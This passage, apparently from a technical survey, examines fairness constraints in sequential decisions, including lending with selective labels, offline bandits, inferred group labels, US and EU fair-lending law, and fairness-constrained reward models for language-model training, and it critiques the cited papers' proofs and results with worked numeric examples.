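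Minimums don't limit inequality above the required level. If the bank found 90 profitable majority applicants, it could approve 90% of the majority and 45% of the minority. A regulator who objects to the gap could require equal approval rates and a majority approval rate of at least 60%. The bank would then have to approve 60 applicants from each group, and its profit would fall from 100 to 40, compared with 80 under parity alone. In the four-rooms grid, no policy could meet a similar pair of requirements, because the diamonds can't travel any faster.

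## What if outcomes, group membership or the reward must be estimated?

A policy can satisfy a fairness constraint on paper and violate it in the world, because the gap that the constraint limits is usually an estimate. Let G be the true gap in benefit between groups 1 and 2, and let e_z be the average amount by which the data or the model overstate group z's benefit. The estimated gap is

$$\hat G=G+(e_1-e_2).$$

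The errors cancel if they are the same for both groups, but they often differ, for instance because a bank has less data on one group.

Optimisation makes the problem worse. Suppose a bank considers 20 policies, each with a true gap of 0.12, and estimates every gap with a standard error of 0.02. Each policy has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet a tolerance of 0.10. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one appears to meet it, and the bank will choose from those that do. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data exposes errors that came from chance, but not errors that every dataset shares.

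### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It doesn't affect demographic parity in approvals, because the bank knows whom it approved. Equal opportunity is harder to measure, because it requires the approval rate among everyone who would have repaid, including people the bank refused.

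*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank can't measure the gap in approval rates between qualified people in two groups by using only the applicants whose outcomes it knows. Those applicants all got loans, so the measured approval rate is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors can hide unequal treatment. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, and the bank approves 90 of them in the majority and 50 in the minority. Its model correctly predicts that 10 refused majority applicants would have repaid, but it identifies only 5 of the 50 such applicants in the minority. The estimated approval rates among people who would repay are 90/100 = 90% and 50/55 = 91%. The bank appears to treat the groups about equally, although the true gap is 40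 percentage points.

Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors distort each criterion. The simplest case is qualification parity, which requires the same share of each group to be qualified:

$$\hat G=G+(r_1e_1-r_2e_2).$$

Here r_z is the share of group z that the bank refuses, and e_z is the average overprediction among those people. The true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the estimated gap and the error term are each within ω/2. For equal opportunity, both limits have to be tighter.

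The bank can't measure the errors directly, because it never sees what refused applicants would have done. It can estimate them from approved applicants by giving more weight to those who resemble refused ones. If a type of applicant makes up 20% of refusals but only 2% of past approvals, each approved person of that type counts ten times. The estimate's uncertainty grows with the size of these weights and shrinks as the bank approves more people. If the bank has never approved anyone of a certain type, no weighting can help, so the method requires every type to have had some chance of approval.

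The resulting guarantee is hard to meet. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a refusal rate of 40% in both groups, the bounds on the average errors can't exceed about 3 percentage points. The argument as printed is also incomplete, because the bound covers only overprediction, and underprediction distorts the estimated gap just as much. Bounding the absolute error would fix this.

Their algorithm, SELLF, combines Yu and colleagues' penalty on the estimated gap with a second penalty on large weights. The second penalty encourages the policy to approve some applicants of the kinds it usually refuses. In a lending simulation, the estimated gap diverged from the true gap when this penalty was too weak. When it was too strong, the policy approved so many people that the gap in accuracy between the groups grew.

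The main lending test used equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money. The published rewards appear to include this amount, so the rewards in the table exclude it.

| Method | True gap | Reward above starting funds |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint (PPO) | 0.38 | 625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 627 |
| Equal Long-term Benefit Rate | 0.30 | 630 |
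| Yu and colleagues' method, given the true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, with no exploration below a 25% chance of approval | 0.05 | 326 |

The fairness methods that relied on approved applicants did little or nothing to close the gap, as the theory predicts. SELLF nearly closed it, but its reward was about 61% lower than the unconstrained lender's. (The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05, not 0.03.) The method that had access to the true outcomes earned less reward than SELLF even though it could have followed the same policy, so its result isn't the best that full information allows.

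The other two simulations were less encouraging. In one, an algorithm chose between jail and bail, and the penalty for releasing someone who reoffended was nine times the reward for a successful release. One comparison method ended every run with exactly its starting 1,000 units, presumably by jailing everyone, and no other method did better. SELLF's gap in accuracy was 0.05, compared with 0.09 without a constraint, but a reward that favours jailing everyone is a poor test of a fair bail policy. In the third simulation, a school chose students for exam preparation. No method reduced the gap in pass rates below 0.12, even when it had the true outcomes, because students' starting positions mattered more than the school's decisions.

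### When one group has less data

Even without a systematic error, a bank may know less about one group than another. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue that applicants shouldn't suffer because past exclusion left the bank with little data about people like them. They list six sources of uncertainty, including disagreement about which inequalities to correct and the unknown outcomes of refused loans.

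One of their proposals is to approve an applicant if the top of the confidence interval exceeds the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant from a well-documented group has an estimated chance of 75%, give or take 3 points, while one from a poorly documented group has 75%, give or take 10. The rule approves only the second, because 85% is above the cut-off and 78% isn't. The rule doesn't use group membership, and the advantage fades as the bank collects more data. The bank still expects to lose money on the loan itself, so the information it gains has to be worth the loss.

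Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending. Exploring among applicants whose confidence intervals overlapped the cut-off gave about the same results as exploring at random. Another method, which is meant to also account for the profits and losses from refused loans, did better on both fairness and profit when the simulated repayment data were biased. When the data were unbiased, it earned slightly less.

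I doubt that this success comes from handling uncertainty well. Let g be the profit on a repaid loan and l the loss on a default. The paper's utility function adds g when the bank refuses someone who would default, and subtracts l when it refuses someone who would repay. These amounts are the wrong way round, since refusing a defaulter saves l and refusing a repayer forgoes g. As printed, the function makes lending the better choice for any applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying, whatever g and l are. Swapping the two amounts returns the cut-off to the bank's break-even point, which was 80% in the earlier examples.

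The training formula instead credits the bank with the predicted profit on loans it refuses, so a model can improve its score just by predicting more repayment. Higher predictions could help when biased data understate how often a group repays, but rewarding them isn't a reliable way to handle missing outcomes.

### Learning from old records

A hospital or pharmacy may be unable to experiment and have to learn from records of past decisions. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, study the case in which each decision affects only one person once. The reward is also the person's benefit, and the constraint limits the gap in average reward:

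$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |V_1(\pi)-V_2(\pi)|\le\varepsilon .$$

The records show only what happened after the action someone actually took. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate each group's reward with a doubly robust estimator, which starts with a model's prediction and corrects it using the records:

$$\hat V_z(\pi)=\frac1{n_z}\sum_{i\in z}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

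where r̂ is the predicted reward and π_b is the old policy. Suppose the old policy chose a patient's reminder time with probability 0.25 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.5. The model predicted a 60% chance that the patient would collect the prescription, and the patient did collect it. The correction is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The average over many patients is accurate if either the predictions or the old policy's probabilities are right, provided that nothing unrecorded affected both the old decisions and the results.

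Their algorithm, GC-PG, uses the Lagrangian method, which in effect gives more weight to the worse-off group's reward and less to the better-off group's. Guo and colleagues point out that the better-off group's weight can become negative. Training then actively lowers that group's reward, which is levelling down. Capping the multipliers at 1 would prevent negative weights, but the policy might then still violate the constraint.

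They compare GC-PG with RobinHood, an algorithm that Metevier and colleagues published in 2019. RobinHood computes an upper bound on the gap that holds with high probability. If the bound is within the tolerance, it maximises reward; otherwise, it minimises the bound. The table shows results for three datasets when the old policy chose at random. The reward is 1 for each correct classification, and the figures are averages over 30 runs.

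| Data and tolerance | Unconstrained: reward, gap | RobinHood: reward, gap | GC-PG: reward, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use by education, 0.03 | 0.526, 0.086 | 0.137, 0.024 | 0.521, 0.033 |
| Income by gender, 0.07 | 0.792, 0.165 | 0.757, 0.083 | 0.801, 0.061 |
| Student grades by parents' education, 0.07 | 0.611, 0.138 | 0.507, 0.042 | 0.612, 0.049 |

Guo and colleagues attribute RobinHood's low rewards to excessive caution, but caution alone can't explain a reward of 0.137. Choosing at random among the four possible actions in the drug data would earn 0.25 with no expected gap.

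More likely, RobinHood never passed its own test. With about 1,300 training records split evenly between two groups, a simple weighted estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 0.07 for a policy that is right half the time, so an upper bound based on it could hardly fall below 0.03. The estimate is much less noisy for a policy that is almost always wrong, because nearly all its rewards are zero. Minimising the bound therefore favours policies that fail both groups equally.

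GC-PG gets a much higher reward on the drug data, but it doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds. Its theorem shows that training converges, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow, but doesn't limit the final gap. GC-PG's average gap exceeded the tolerance in six of the 15 combinations of data, protected attribute and old policy. RobinHood's did so in five, despite its high-confidence design.

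Guo and colleagues also used 320,120 records of prescription reminders to choose when to send each message. The table shows the estimated share of patients who responded.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Optimised without a constraint | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| GC-PG | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The constraint seems useful here. Compared with the unconstrained policy, men gain two points and women lose one, and both do better than in the original records. However, nobody tested the new policy on patients. The paper also describes the outcome sometimes as collecting a prescription and sometimes as clicking on a message, which is a much weaker sign of benefit.

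To choose a tolerance, Guo and colleagues suggest training policies with several values and discarding any policy that another one beats for both groups. The designer then picks the remaining policy with the smallest gap. This protects against levelling down if the set includes a better alternative, though choosing on estimated rewards again risks picking a policy that looks good because of chance errors.

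### When group membership is missing or barred

So far, we have assumed that the decision-maker knows everyone's group. Lenders often don't, and they may try to infer race from names and addresses. Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants are in the majority group and 20% are in the minority, and the bank approves 70% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants. It infers the wrong group for 10% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. If these errors are unrelated to approval within each group, the approval rates for the inferred groups are 69% and 57%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, so the bank appears to meet a tolerance of 0.15 (15 points) when it doesn't.

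The bank can easily correct this error if it knows how accurate its labels are. Suppose 95% of the applicants it labels as majority are majority applicants, as are 33% of those it labels as minority. The difference between these shares is 0.61, and dividing the measured gap of 12 points by 0.61 recovers the true gap of 20 points. But the correction may fail once the bank optimises its policy using the labels, because the bank can close the measured gap by approving profitable majority applicants whom it has mislabelled as minority.

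Even when the bank knows people's groups, the law may forbid it to use them in decisions. That rules out the usual solution to a parity constraint, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. The bank can still calculate the gap from group membership, but everyone with the same record x must have the same chance of approval:

$$\frac{\nu\big((1,x),\text{offer}\big)}{\nu(1,x)}=\frac{\nu\big((2,x),\text{offer}\big)}{\nu(2,x)} .$$

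Like the similarity rule, this constraint isn't linear if loans affect people's later records.

A shared rule can also be expensive. In the earlier example with high and low scorers, exact demographic parity cost the bank five times as much under a shared rule as under group-specific rules.

With more information about applicants, the bank can use a substitute for group membership, such as lower cut-offs in districts where many minority applicants live. This also helps majority applicants in those districts and misses minority applicants elsewhere. The proof that a parity constraint can't reduce the worse-off group's benefit no longer applies, because it relies on separate rules for each group.

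The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, so openly using a different cut-off for each race would almost certainly be illegal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has also long restricted when lenders may ask about these characteristics, with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring home loans.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the amended regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of neutral rules. The amendment removes an "effects test" that dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It also prohibits or restricts special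 credit programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. This narrows one of the few legal ways to treat groups differently to help a disadvantaged one.

Even after the change, disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). But the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to challenge the new regulation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second such suit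 (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). For credit cards and personal loans, a US lender that limits its approval gap now does so mainly because of state law or its own policy.

EU law still includes a test for unequal effects. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. But the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with listed exceptions, so a lender may lack the data it needs to check for such a disadvantage. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added another exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions.

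Lee and colleagues warn that exploring through random decisions could violate European non-discrimination law, because it gives similar people different answers. But exploration is also how a lender learns about people it would otherwise refuse, so protecting current applicants from arbitrary decisions can leave the lender with too little information to judge future applicants.

### Fairness in a learned reward

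Developers of language models usually have to estimate the reward too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model is the policy, and training adjusts it to produce answers with high scores.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put fairness constraints on the reward model. Their method, FARO, uses the probability that the reward model gives to a person's actual choice,

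$$p=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Groups can describe the user or the people mentioned in the prompt. FARO trains the reward model to fit the preference data while limiting one of three gaps:

- Its version of demographic parity requires the average p to be similar across groups.
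- Its version of equalised odds requires this separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- Its version of counterfactual fairness requires the average p to be similar among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

These names are misleading, because the parity constraint requires the model to predict each group's preferences about equally well and doesn't directly restrict the content of the answers. If annotators in every group favour stereotyped answers equally often, a reward model can learn to score those answers higher and still satisfy the constraint.

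The equalised-odds version can be satisfied even when accuracy differs greatly between groups. Suppose the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly for one group and 60% for another, and p averages 0.9 for correct rankings and 0.3 for wrong ones in both groups. The equalised-odds gap is zero, although the parity gap is 0.18. The third constraint doesn't involve a causal model or measure what would happen if someone's group were different.

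To save computation, FARO compares every group with one reference group. With nine groups, demographic parity then requires 16 inequalities instead of 72, but two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can differ from each other by up to 0.10.

Choi and colleagues prove that the reward model's gap exceeds the chosen tolerance by at most the sum of three error terms, from imperfect training, a limited number of iterations and limited data. The data term depends on the size of the smallest group. If the hidden constant were 1 and the bound had a 5% chance of failing, this term would be about 0.17 for a group with 100 examples and about 0.02 for one with 10,000. The proof averages the model's parameters over training and assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the reward models in the experiments.

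### Does a fair reward model give a fair policy?

Choi and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. This is weaker than what they claim, because both policies could still be more unfair than a given tolerance allows.

The proof of the weaker claim has a problem as well. The standard training objective penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, and its best policy is

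$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A smaller gap in the reward does not always lead to a smaller gap in the policy, contrary to a claim in the proof. An invented example shows this. Each prompt has two possible answers, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.1.

| Reward model | p for group 1 | p for group 2 | Reward gap | Preferred answer, group 1 | Preferred answer, group 2 |
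|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 on every prompt | 0.60 on every prompt | 0.20 | 100% | 98% |
| "Fair" | 0.70 on every prompt | 0.95 on half, 0.45 on half | 0 | 100% | 56% |

Dividing by β multiplies every score difference by ten. A slight preference for the right answer becomes near certainty, and a slight preference for the wrong one gives the right answer only a 12% chance. The constraint averages p over prompts, so very high confidence on some prompts can offset wrong rankings on others. The proof doesn't establish the theorem's conclusion, although the conclusion may often hold in practice and FARO's training might rarely produce such a reward model.

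Choi and colleagues also prove that training can increase the policy's gap by at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference model. For D = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. For D of 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't constrain a gap between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

The main language-model experiments use the reward model to choose among answers, not to train a policy, so they don't settle the question. Choi and colleagues used three small language models to train reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences with demographic information. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, and a bias score measures how far the wrong answers follow stereotypes.

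| Model | Original bias | Parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case. Accuracy on these questions changed by less than two points for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi. Equalised odds helped least. However, the baselines were the original language models, not reward models trained on the same preferences without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data.

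In a second test, the reward model picked the best of ten generated answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. Toxicity fell substantially for Gemma but only slightly for the other two models. So FARO looks promising as a filter for answers, but its effect on a policy trained with reinforcement learning is still uncertain.

### Constraining the language model itself

Safe RLHF (2023) constrains the policy. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to solve a constrained MDP with the learned cost. The constraint limits average harm but doesn't compare groups, so a model could satisfy it even if most of the harm fell on one group.

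A designer could adapt the idea by using the signed cost for demographic parity, with the estimated quality of an answer as the benefit. As long as the policy can't affect which groups the prompts come from, this is an ordinary fixed cost, and training would measure the gap in the answers the policy actually gives. The quality estimates could still overrate one group's answers relative to another's, and training would then exploit the difference. Fresh human ratings from each group would help detect this.

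FARO also has a version for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. This version defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving that answer to the reference model's, and applies the same constraints to that reward. The reward measures change from the reference model, so constraining it can't guarantee a fair policy. If training changes nothing, every reward is zero, p is 0.5 for every pair, and all the gaps are zero, however biased the reference model is.

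A language model also performs many tasks, and equal quality in one doesn't imply equal quality in another. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* limits the gap in returns for every task and every pair of groups:

$$|J_i(r_m)-J_j(r_m)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all groups } i,j\text{ and tasks } m.$$

With ten tasks and three groups, this makes 60 inequalities. The method extends Satija and colleagues' algorithm. With high probability, it satisfies every limit throughout learning, but it needs a starting policy that is already fair on every task.

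The paper gives fine-tuning language models as one motivation, but its experiments use simpler problems. In a version of River Swim, one task rewards the agent for reaching the far end and the other for passing a point on the way. Both tasks require swimming in the same direction, but Satija and colleagues' method, trained to be fair on the first task, clearly violated the limit on the second.

The other experiments trained pairs of simulated robots to run forwards and backwards. The comparison method alternated its constraint between the two tasks. Constraining both tasks at once reduced the larger of the two gaps by 17% to 58%, depending on the pair. For an ordinary half-cheetah robot and one with bigger feet, the larger gap fell from 392 to 166.
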